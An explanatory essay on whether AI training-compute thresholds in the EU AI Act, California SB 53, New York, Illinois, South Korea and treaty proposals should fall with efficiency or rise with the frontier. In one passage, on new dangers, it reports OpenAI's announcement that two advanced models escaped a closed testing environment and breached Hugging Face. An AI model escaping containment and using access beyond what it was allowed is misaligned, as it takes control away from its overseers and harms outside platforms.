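# Should AI compute thresholds fall with efficiency or rise with the frontier?

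## What compute thresholds do and why a fixed number changes in effect

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to an AI model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, use 10^26, ten times as much. The duties vary, but most involve providing information or preparing for risks, such as notifying an authority, assessing models for severe risks, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents.

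The effect of a fixed threshold changes over time because developers learn each year to reach a given capability with less computation, while the largest training runs keep growing. People who agree that a threshold is useful therefore disagree about which way it should move. Some want a falling threshold, which legislators or regulators would lower over time so that it keeps covering models of a fixed capability. This would bring ever smaller developers under the law. Others want a rising threshold, which would stay at a set distance from the largest training runs. The duties would then remain with a few leading laboratories, and the law would no longer cover a dangerous capability once it had spread to many other developers.

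### Counting operations as a first filter

A FLOP count is a total number of operations, while chip speed is measured in operations per second. The two are easy to confuse. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a law firm's summary, gives the Korean threshold for cumulative compute in operations "per second". Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how to convert one into the other. An NVIDIA A100, an AI chip, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that top speed adds up to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 10,000 of these chips for about a year.

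This total appeals to regulators largely for practical reasons. Developers plan large training runs carefully because they are expensive, and can estimate the FLOP count from the model's design and the amount of data before training begins. Duties can therefore start early, including any duty to protect the model from theft while it is being trained. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Act's recitals presume that a provider will know in advance that a model is going to cross the threshold, and the provider then has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office. Outsiders can also check the count, since a company that rents out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its training data.

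Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million and a run of 10^25 about $7 million. They assumed a fairly optimistic rental price for chips and left out the cost of staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore exempts most start-ups and university groups without naming them.

The link with capability is the most important of the reasons and the most contested. It rests on scaling laws, the measured pattern that a model's loss, or error in predicting data, falls as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on useful tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if they are misused or behave in ways their developers did not intend. Each of these links is loose. Capabilities can jump while loss declines smoothly, and risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can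 defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", but argue that better proxies are much harder to measure and cannot be measured before training. A developer can also deliberately make a model do badly on a capability test, whereas cutting training compute without changing the methods actually makes the model weaker.

From this they conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold only as an initial filter to pick out models for testing, and then use the test results to decide which safeguards the developer must keep. EU law has other filters of this type. For example, an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess the systemic risks it creates. The AI Act's compute threshold works in roughly the same way. A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the provider may contest the presumption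 with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). This somewhat softens the dispute over whether thresholds should fall or rise. If the threshold is too low, a developer that can contest the presumption has to do some extra testing and paperwork, but if it is too high, the regulator lacks information and the developer has no presumption to contest.

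Laws and proposals also differ on which training compute to count. Developers usually train a model in one very large run, called pre-training, and then improve it with smaller amounts of further training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because the later stages usually took about 1% as much compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Legislators have mostly counted the later stages too. The New York and Illinois definitions include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward), and a recital of the AI Act adds the generation of synthetic data. The 1% figure dates from 2024, and the choice matters more as developers use more compute in the later stages.

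### Three trends that people confuse

Using data to the end of 2023, Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, doubling every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about twenty months.

Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, doubled every 2.1 years for the processors used in machine learning, according to 2023 research that Heim and Koessler cite. That is growth of about 40% a year, which explains only a modest part of a fourfold yearly increase in the computation used for training runs. Most of the increase has to come from larger budgets, and Heim and Koessler also attribute it mainly to investment.

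Algorithmic efficiency also improves, as better methods and data let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. This trend matters most to the dispute, but researchers do not agree on its rate. Heim and Koessler could point to only a few papers that had tried to measure it, and researchers had not settled on which performance test to use. The two rates above are also a few years old, so they are more useful for comparing relative size than for forecasting.

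The differences are easiest to see by changing one trend at a time. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and better methods halve the compute needed for any given capability, a model at the threshold will be as capable as one that previously needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A capability that used to appear at the threshold will now appear at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, where the law does not apply. If instead the price of computation halves, a model at the threshold will have the same capabilities as before, but on the 2024 estimate it will cost $35 million instead of $70 million, so more developers can afford one. If the leading laboratory quadruples its budget and nothing else changes, a model at the threshold will have the same capabilities and price but will be further behind the best model.

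Only algorithmic efficiency changes what a given number of FLOP can do. Price-performance changes who can pay for it, and growth in the largest training runs changes how it compares with what the leaders use. A legislator who wants the threshold to keep marking the same capability has to lower it as efficiency improves, while one who wants it to keep covering the same small group of companies has to raise it as the largest runs grow. Cheaper computation gives the second legislator a reason to raise the threshold, but gives the first no reason to change it, since a model at the threshold is as dangerous as before.

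Heim and Koessler point out that better methods put a given capability within reach of more developers, so a threshold lowered to match efficiency gains would cover more and more firms with few resources for compliance. They call this a possible "regulatory dilemma". They also regard the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall, because society may meanwhile get better at coping with a familiar capability.

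A model that seemed harmless after pre-training may also become more capable later, with almost nothing added to its FLOP count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They suggest that regulators could allow for this with a safety margin of about an order of magnitude. However, they doubt that such enhancements can make a model more capable than others trained with several orders of magnitude more compute.

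One proposed remedy is to regulate by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. This would put models trained at different times on one scale. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against it in 2024 because efficiency is hard to measure and outsiders can hardly verify a model's effective compute.

### Above, at or below the frontier

The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. Heim and Koessler classify thresholds by their position relative to it, and in mid-2024 they gave a range of training compute for each position.

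A threshold above the frontier (then 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP) covers only models larger than any yet built, whose abilities nobody has seen. There will be few of them, so the burden is light, but a risky model may already exist below the threshold. A threshold at the frontier (then 10^25 to 10^26) also covers the best existing models, which makes sense if those already show warning signs or if a government wants to check what their developers report. A threshold below the frontier (then 10^24 to 10^25) gives a wide margin of safety but is the most likely to burden developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

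The first American threshold was set above the frontier. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which is no longer in force, required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. The EU set its threshold at the frontier, at 10^25 operations. By the same date, one model available in the Union had officially crossed it, and outside estimates put a few others above it, including GPT-4.

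These positions do not last. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year after July 2024, the range that Heim and Koessler gave for the frontier would have moved up by a factor of ten by about March 2026. Without any legislature changing either number, 10^26 would have gone from the top of the range to the bottom, and 10^25 would have ended up a factor of ten below it. This is an extrapolation, and the growth may have slowed. Still, the number of covered models seems likely to rise. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's note of July 2026, counts only "a handful" of models above 10^26 and reports a projection by unnamed analysts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

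### Who may change the numbers

| Law | Threshold | Status | Who may change the number | Direction in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force | European Commission, by delegated act | Must "reflect the state of the art" |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Should apply to models "at the frontier" |
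| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | From 1 January 2027 | Legislature, after yearly reports from 2028 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | From 1 January 2027 | Legislature, after yearly reports from 2029 | None |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | In force since 22 January 2026 | Apparently the government, by amending subordinate rules | None in the number itself; a further criterion is state-of-the-art technology |

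The European Commission has the strongest mandate to change its threshold. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, it "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". It does this by delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without new legislation. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering the same capability, but hardware efficiency is no reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler suspect that its inclusion "might reflect a misunderstanding", at least if the drafters meant cheaper computation.

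The rest of the Act suggests a rising threshold. The number stands in for "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a group that changes over time, arguing that lawmakers who meant the best models of a particular year would have named the year. The Commission appears to agree. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". It could do this by changing the value or adding thresholds. The answers do not bind the Commission, but the Commission would draft the change. It may also designate individual models as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as their number of users, so a higher threshold would not have to exempt every model below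 it. The Commission's *Article 51* page still gave 10^25 on 30 April 2026.

California's legislators stated their aim more explicitly and kept the decision for themselves. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must assess the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, then recommend whether to update them. The updated definitions would apply "frontier model" to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and "frontier developer" to companies at that frontier. In effect, this describes a threshold that rises with the frontier. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise describes the review as a response to "scope creep" once more models cross a fixed number. A third definition adds a revenue test that places the heaviest duties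 on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The department can only advise. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that any update needs a vote of the Legislature. Under amendments described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier California bill, SB 1047, might have let a new state division update the definition of a covered model itself from 2027, but the bill did not become law. The state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing under the new review as of 7 August 2026, nearly five months before the first is due.

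AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, includes a finding about the models that a rising threshold leaves out. It says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. California has in effect left the case for a falling threshold to a later law.

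New York and Illinois adopted California's number and its $500 million test, but not its statement of aim. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the RAISE Act, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that will report every year from 2028 and may recommend updates to the law. The office can also make rules to implement the law, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute and no clause mentions a power to change it. The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, provides for similar yearly reports from 2029 by the state's emergency management agency, and it also has no clause on changing the number. Governor Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both states' texts leave officials free to recommend either a higher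 or a lower number.

South Korea sets its compute threshold below the level of statute. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) attributes the 10^26 FLOP threshold for "high-performance AI" to a Ministry of Science and ICT notice for the Enforcement Decree. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* says the drafts rank the Act first, then the decree, then notices and guidelines, so the government can apparently revise the figure without a new Act. To fall under the duties for high-performance AI, a model must also meet all the other conditions listed in ZwillGen's summary, including the use of state-of-the-art technology. As frontier models advance, an older model could stop meeting that condition even if the threshold never changes. In January 2026, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the criteria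 would cover only a very limited set of advanced models.

All five laws rely on people to revise a fixed figure. Heim and Koessler describe an alternative in which legislators could tie the threshold to the training compute of the largest model at any given time, or set it an order of magnitude below that. The threshold would then change with the largest runs without a vote or delegated act, though Heim and Koessler would still let regulators correct it as they learn which models are risky. They wanted officials to review the number at least every couple of months. California will do so once a year, and at fourfold annual growth the compute used in the largest runs would quadruple between reviews.

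Automatic rules also have problems. Whether a developer is covered would depend on the size of a rival's completed training run. That is hard to reconcile with another instruction in California's review clause, which says developers should, as far as possible, be able to tell before training whether the law will apply to them. Someone would also have to know the size of the largest run. Both of the rules that Heim and Koessler offer as examples raise the threshold. A rule that lowered it would need an agreed rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, and no such rate exists.

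## The case for lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient

Supporters of a falling threshold argue that governments put duties on the developers of large models because of what those models might do, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold that covers every model with a dangerous capability when the law takes effect will miss many such models a few years later.

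To keep covering that capability, the number has to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach it. A short formula gives the threshold in any year:

T(t) = T0 / g^t

T(t) is the threshold t years after the law takes effect, and T0 is the initial threshold. The compute a developer needs to reach the same capability falls each year by a factor of g, the yearly efficiency factor. If g is 3, the threshold falls each year to a third of its previous value. If methods stop improving, g is 1 and the threshold stays the same.

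For a law that starts at 10^26 FLOP, the value of g makes a large difference within a few years:

| Years after the start | Threshold if g = 2 | Threshold if g = 3 | Threshold if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^22 |

The middle column uses a rate from earlier research by Ho and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rate. That paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. At this rate, the threshold falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. After five years, the threshold is almost a hundred times as high for g = 2 as for g = 5, so a legislator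 who adopts the formula is also relying on an estimate of g.

The formula also cannot correct a bad starting number, because it keeps the threshold tied to whatever capability T0 represented at the start. The American threshold of 2023 was set above the frontier, so there was no observed capability for a falling threshold to track. Another weakness is that the formula assumes steady progress. Ho and colleagues, cited by Scher and colleagues, estimate that the transformer (the design behind today's language models) alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A threshold falling threefold a year would take nearly two years to catch up with a jump of that size.

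### Bans, approvals and reports

Not all supporters of a falling threshold want it for the same purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), a Time magazine article, calls for an outright ban on training runs above the threshold. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in large training runs, which he thought far too short. He wanted governments to cap the compute used in any training run and lower the cap as training algorithms became more efficient.

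His ceiling would apply worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wants governments to shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He gives neither a starting number nor a rate of decline, so officials could not apply the proposal as written.

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) applies the principle in a draft treaty with two thresholds. States would regulate developers above a "danger threshold" and forbid development above a higher "moratorium threshold". Most AI development would fall below the danger threshold and continue as before. Article 3 of the draft states that the initial thresholds are imperfect and will need to come down as algorithms and other techniques improve. A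 related policy paper, *Taking Control* (2023), suggests setting the first moratorium threshold at 10^24 FLOP and having a new international body update it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that they generally call for lower thresholds than existing legislation does. The thresholds are lower, even though a ban burdens developers far more than a duty to report, because the aims differ. A reporting law only needs to cover models large enough to be worth asking about, but a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe has to stop developers before they reach the dangerous size, and nobody knows what that size is.

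The MIRI team's draft is the most detailed of these proposals. Its purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more compute, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

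To train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need what amounts to a licence. Before training began, the developer's government would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers would need no approval and nobody would monitor them.

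Scher and colleagues would allow these thresholds to change but set no schedule for lowering them. The head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either country could stop a lower threshold from lasting. The technical body could also propose a higher threshold. Monitoring the medium-sized runs would give its officials some evidence of how far methods had improved despite the agreement.

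The starting threshold in MIRI's *Considerations for Setting the FLOP Thresholds in Our Example International AI Agreement* already allows for some efficiency gains, because MIRI expects an agreement to take effect one to two years after the time of writing. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would by then be about as capable as one that previously needed 3 to 9 × 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were close to the frontier in 2025, used roughly 4 and 5 × 10^24. A threshold that looks severe when drafted would therefore allow new models of about that quality by the time it applied. MIRI adds that newer data suggest efficiency is improving much faster than threefold a year, in which case the threshold would allow such models sooner.

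A much milder proposal came out of the online discussion of Executive Order 14110, which only required companies to report large training runs. Participants worried that a company with better methods could train an equally capable model just below the threshold and not have to report it. An efficiency-adjustable threshold would close this gap. Regulators would estimate how much compute ordinary methods need to reach a worrying capability, for example 10^26 FLOP. A company using ordinary methods would report any run above that amount, while one with methods four times as efficient would report any run above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

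Unlike the formula above, which lowers the threshold for everyone on the same date, adjusting it for each developer spares those who use old methods and whose small runs are harmless. But regulators would need to know how good each company's methods are, which companies keep secret and would have a reason to understate. Heim and Koessler's objection to effective compute, that outsiders can hardly verify it, applies fully here. Regulators would also have to revise the baseline whenever an advanced method became ordinary.

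The harm from a mistake depends heavily on what the law requires. If officials overestimate g and the threshold falls too fast, a reporting rule produces some useless reports, while a ban prevents harmless models from being built. Current laws mostly require developers to provide information and make preparations, so the treaty drafters' choice of 10^24 FLOP is weak evidence for where a state legislature should set its threshold. Their argument for lowering the threshold over time applies more readily to a reporting law than their specific number does.

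### Why MIRI's draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues do not think a falling threshold alone could hold back superintelligence for long. Their draft relies on inspectors to monitor how AI chips are used, and requires anyone with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which are chips made for AI data centres, cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate.

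At this rate, a limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would fall to the capacity of a single ordinary PC after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

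Their alternative is to slow the improvement in efficiency itself, bringing g in the formula close to 1 so that the threshold hardly has to move. The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. A similar draft treaty, published with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes training methods designed for consumer hardware among the research to be restricted.

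Barnett (2025), who is also on the MIRI team, concludes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even though researchers need computers to test their ideas. The paper estimates how much compute went into developing a set of past innovations. About half of them would still have been possible under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or under a limit of eight H100s. The compute used for the more demanding innovations doubled each year, so a cap might restrict future innovations more. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a ban on large training runs would bring g down to 1.

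In its draft, the MIRI team gives qualified support to a falling threshold. The team accepts that a fixed number loses its meaning as methods improve, and wants officials to be able to lower it. But if efficiency keeps improving at close to the past rate, they expect the threshold to become unenforceable, and they would rather restrict research, though they concede that this is normally a bad idea. A state reporting law can miss a few models without failing altogether, so people who only want such a law to keep up with efficiency can support a falling threshold without supporting limits on research.

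### When one model is enough

Missing a few models matters more for some kinds of harm than for others. Some harms grow with the number of people who use a model. If a small company's system gives biased advice to a few hundred customers, the damage is limited, so a law that concentrates on the largest companies will cover most of the problem. Such a law works much less well when a single model in the wrong hands could cause a catastrophe, because the damage then doesn't depend on the developer's size.

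The risk then also depends on how many developers can build such a model. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5% with five developers and about 63% with a hundred. The chance per developer may change as the capability spreads, but the example shows why someone who fears this kind of harm would not be satisfied with a law that covers only the first five.

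Scher and colleagues draw a comparison with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which probably kept the number of nuclear states down but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring weapons. They argue that a similar record would not be good enough for superintelligence, because its creation "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They also reject the hope that society will have adapted by the time small developers catch up, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have the better tools for a time.

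This reasoning explains why MIRI's team accepts a burden on small developers that would otherwise look excessive. The team does not regard current frontier models as dangerous in the relevant sense, yet its draft would ban training new models weaker than some already in use. The team defends this on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. They compare it to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. They also admit that setting the threshold too low would waste much value.

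The case for lowering the threshold depends largely on how likely human extinction is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would justify the agreement, and they think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe in time. A reader who finds extinction far less likely can still favour a falling threshold because AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological weapons. However, that harm would be smaller than extinction, and better defences could reduce it, so there would be less reason to place heavy burdens on every small developer.

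### Universities, hobbyists and home computers

The formula has no floor. At a threefold yearly gain, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP reaches 10^22 after a little more than eight years. MIRI puts the cost of a run of 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars, so one of 10^22 would cost about $10,000 even if computing became no cheaper. University groups and some hobbyists could easily afford that, so a law written for a few of the world's richest companies would by then also apply to some student and hobby projects.

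One reply is to give small developers lighter duties. A short notice to a regulator costs much less than a full safety assessment, and a law can reserve the expensive duties for large companies. California already does this with its revenue test, so lowering only the compute threshold there would put only the lighter duties on small firms. This answers most of the complaint about cost. But the strongest reason for lowering the threshold is that one careless or malicious developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a short notice would not prevent that, though the government might at least learn from it which developers to watch.

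Restricting hardware would let governments leave most small developers alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that someone with 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist could therefore train small models freely but would have no practical way to train a forbidden one. They chose the 16-chip limit partly because few individuals own that many, and they allow that it may have to drop to eight. The approach works only while a dangerous model needs a lot of hardware, which is why they want to stop research that would make training more efficient.

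Others accept losing some beneficial uses of AI. Yudkowsky considered one exception to his ban, for systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but said he would abandon it at once if it complicated matters. Scher and colleagues leave more room for exceptions. Their technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and could let such projects exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. They acknowledge that their agreement would still give up some beneficial uses and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

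Critics' greatest worry is political. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* warns that a global government strong enough to enforce a moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is worse in this respect, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence would put enormous power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. Their response is reasonable while enforcement means inspecting data centres, but it weakens as the threshold falls, because a limit that reached home computers would require the authorities to know what people run on them.

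## The case for raising the threshold with the largest models

Supporters of a rising threshold have three separate reasons for keeping safety duties on the developers of the largest models. First, new dangers are most likely to appear in the most capable models. Second, models that once caused alarm may prove harmless when researchers study them. Third, compliance costs weigh most on small firms, and regulators don't have the staff to supervise hundreds of them.

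The reasons are independent. A legislator who thinks last year's models are dangerous could still want to spare small firms, and one who cares little about small firms could still see no point in regulating models that testers have cleared. The reasons also lead to somewhat different rules.

### A threshold tied to the largest training run

The simplest rising rule sets the threshold at a fixed fraction of the largest training run:

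T(t) = F(t) / 10^k

T(t) is the threshold at time t, F(t) is the compute used in the largest training run up to that time, and k is the distance between them in orders of magnitude. With k = 0, the law covers only models whose training compute matches or exceeds the record. With k = 1, the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. Heim and Koessler offer these two automatic rules as examples.

k sets how far a developer can fall behind the leader before its duties end. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, each unit of k corresponds to a lag of about 20 months. The table assumes a largest run of 10^27 FLOP for illustration.

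| k | Threshold as a share of the largest run | Threshold if the largest run is 10^27 FLOP | Time until a record-sized run falls below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All of it | 10^27 | Until someone trains a larger model |
| 0.5 | About a third | 3.2 × 10^26 | About 10 months |
| 1 | A tenth | 10^26 | About 20 months |
| 2 | A hundredth | 10^25 | About 40 months |

In this example, California's threshold is at k = 1 and the EU's is at k = 2. If neither threshold changes, both values of k will grow by about 0.6 a year. If growth in the largest runs slowed to twofold a year, each unit of k would correspond to about 40 months instead of 20.

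One weakness of the formula is that a single developer can change everyone else's duties. Suppose k is 1, the record is 10^26 FLOP, and one company then trains a model with 10^27. The threshold rises from 10^25 to 10^26, and every rival just short of the old record is no longer covered, even though its models haven't changed. A regulator could reduce this problem by using the third- or fifth-largest developer's biggest run instead of the record.

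Another weakness is measurement. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that compute thresholds are practical only if regulators settle what developers should count. Under this formula, a dispute over how to count the largest run's compute affects every developer, whereas a dispute under a fixed threshold affects only one.

### New dangers and the most capable models

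Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, bases its argument on "anticipated" risks. These come from capabilities that no model has yet but that developers may soon reach, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The leading companies were improving their models mainly by using more compute, so such a capability would probably appear first in a model trained with more compute than any before it.

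According to the article, frontier models also tend to arrive in waves. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly equal capabilities and used similar amounts of compute. A regulator could therefore set the threshold between two waves, for example above the compute used for GPT-4 and below what people then expected for GPT-5. It would have every model above the threshold tested for dangerous capabilities and raise the threshold again if the tests found none.

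Heim and Koessler likewise think models above the current frontier are the most important to cover, because their capabilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. They add that some improvements made after pre-training work better on larger models, so these improvements are unlikely to let smaller models overtake larger ones.

Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal article, reports OpenAI's announcement that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. This 2026 incident fits the argument because the models that did something new and harmful were among the most capable of their time. However, it supports a compute threshold only if the most capable models are also trained with the most compute.

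Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, questioned that link in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He pointed to o1, a family of OpenAI models trained with reinforcement learning to reason about a question before answering. They seemed to do better with more time to reason, which uses inference compute (computation used when someone runs a model) instead of training compute. Ball thought o1-preview and o1-mini probably would not have counted as covered models under SB 1047, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models.

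Transformer suggests that a law could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or could cover any model whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold. The article admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". The capability test would cover models like o1, but applying it would require testing models below the threshold, and avoiding that work is one of the main reasons to have a threshold. Counting more kinds of compute is easier, at least for reinforcement learning, which happens before release.

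### Releasing models that turn out to be harmless

The second argument depends on what researchers learn once a model exists. Heim and Koessler point out that regulators put duties on large models as a precaution, because the models might be dangerous. If testing shows that models of a certain size pose little risk, the precaution has served its purpose, so Heim and Koessler expect the threshold to rise as understanding improves. Society may also get better at coping with a capability, and then only larger models would pose the same level of risk as before.

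This argument from harmlessness supports raising the threshold only as far as the evidence shows that models are harmless. The formula above raises it whenever someone trains a larger model, whatever the tests have found. If testers found that models trained with 10^26 FLOP gave serious help with biological weapons, the threshold should stay at or below 10^26, even after the leading developers had moved on to 10^27. Transformer's procedure fits the argument better than the formula, because the regulator raises the threshold only after clean test results.

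Even clean test results are a doubtful reason to raise the threshold, because they apply to the models tested, not to all models trained with the same amount of compute. Suppose testers clear every model trained with 10^25 FLOP this year. If efficiency triples each year, a developer using 10^25 FLOP two years from now could build a model that would have needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP today, and this year's tests would provide little evidence about its safety.

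It is better to exempt harmless models one at a time. The EU's AI Act already allows this, since a provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. If the provider succeeds, the older model is exempt, while the threshold still applies to new models trained with the same compute. But each provider has to gather evidence and argue its case, which is easier for a large company than for a start-up.

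Test results also provide limited reassurance. According to Heim and Koessler, proving that a model lacks a capability is difficult, and slightly rewording a question can change the result considerably. When they wrote in 2024, researchers still disagreed about what counted as an adequate test, and the first paper on testing for dangerous capabilities was only about a year old. Years of public use without serious harm would add useful evidence, but a regulator that waited for them would raise the threshold slowly.

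### Small firms and small regulators

Ball argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more of the industry, so legislators will have to raise it gradually to avoid burdening start-ups. This argument from cost does not depend on smaller models being safe.

Small firms suffer most because much of the cost of compliance doesn't shrink with the model. Suppose that testing a model and preparing the documents costs $1 million. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of training costs, this would add about 1.4% to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run and 14% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run. For a 10^24 FLOP run, compliance would cost more than training.

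Transformer argues against critics who want to replace compute thresholds with direct measurement of dangerous capabilities. Someone would then have to run expensive evaluations on every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no risk. The article calls this a "death knell" for many start-ups. With a slowly rising threshold, only a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to comply, and they can afford it.

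Regulators would benefit too. Reports are useful only if officials check them, and a regulator with a fixed staff can check each one more carefully when fewer developers have to report. Stricter rules may also be acceptable if they apply to only a few companies. Heim and Koessler generally oppose using compute alone to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt, but they are more open to it when the threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies.

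Raising the threshold may exempt models that are still dangerous. Heim and Koessler accept that a regulator might raise it as computation gets cheaper, but say the regulator would then be accepting a higher level of risk for society.

If the aim is only to protect small firms, the threshold could follow the price of computation instead of the size of the largest training run. SB 1047 moved in this direction when later versions kept the original threshold of 10^26 operations but added a condition that training cost more than $100 million. Ball notes that this in effect raises the compute threshold as computation gets cheaper.

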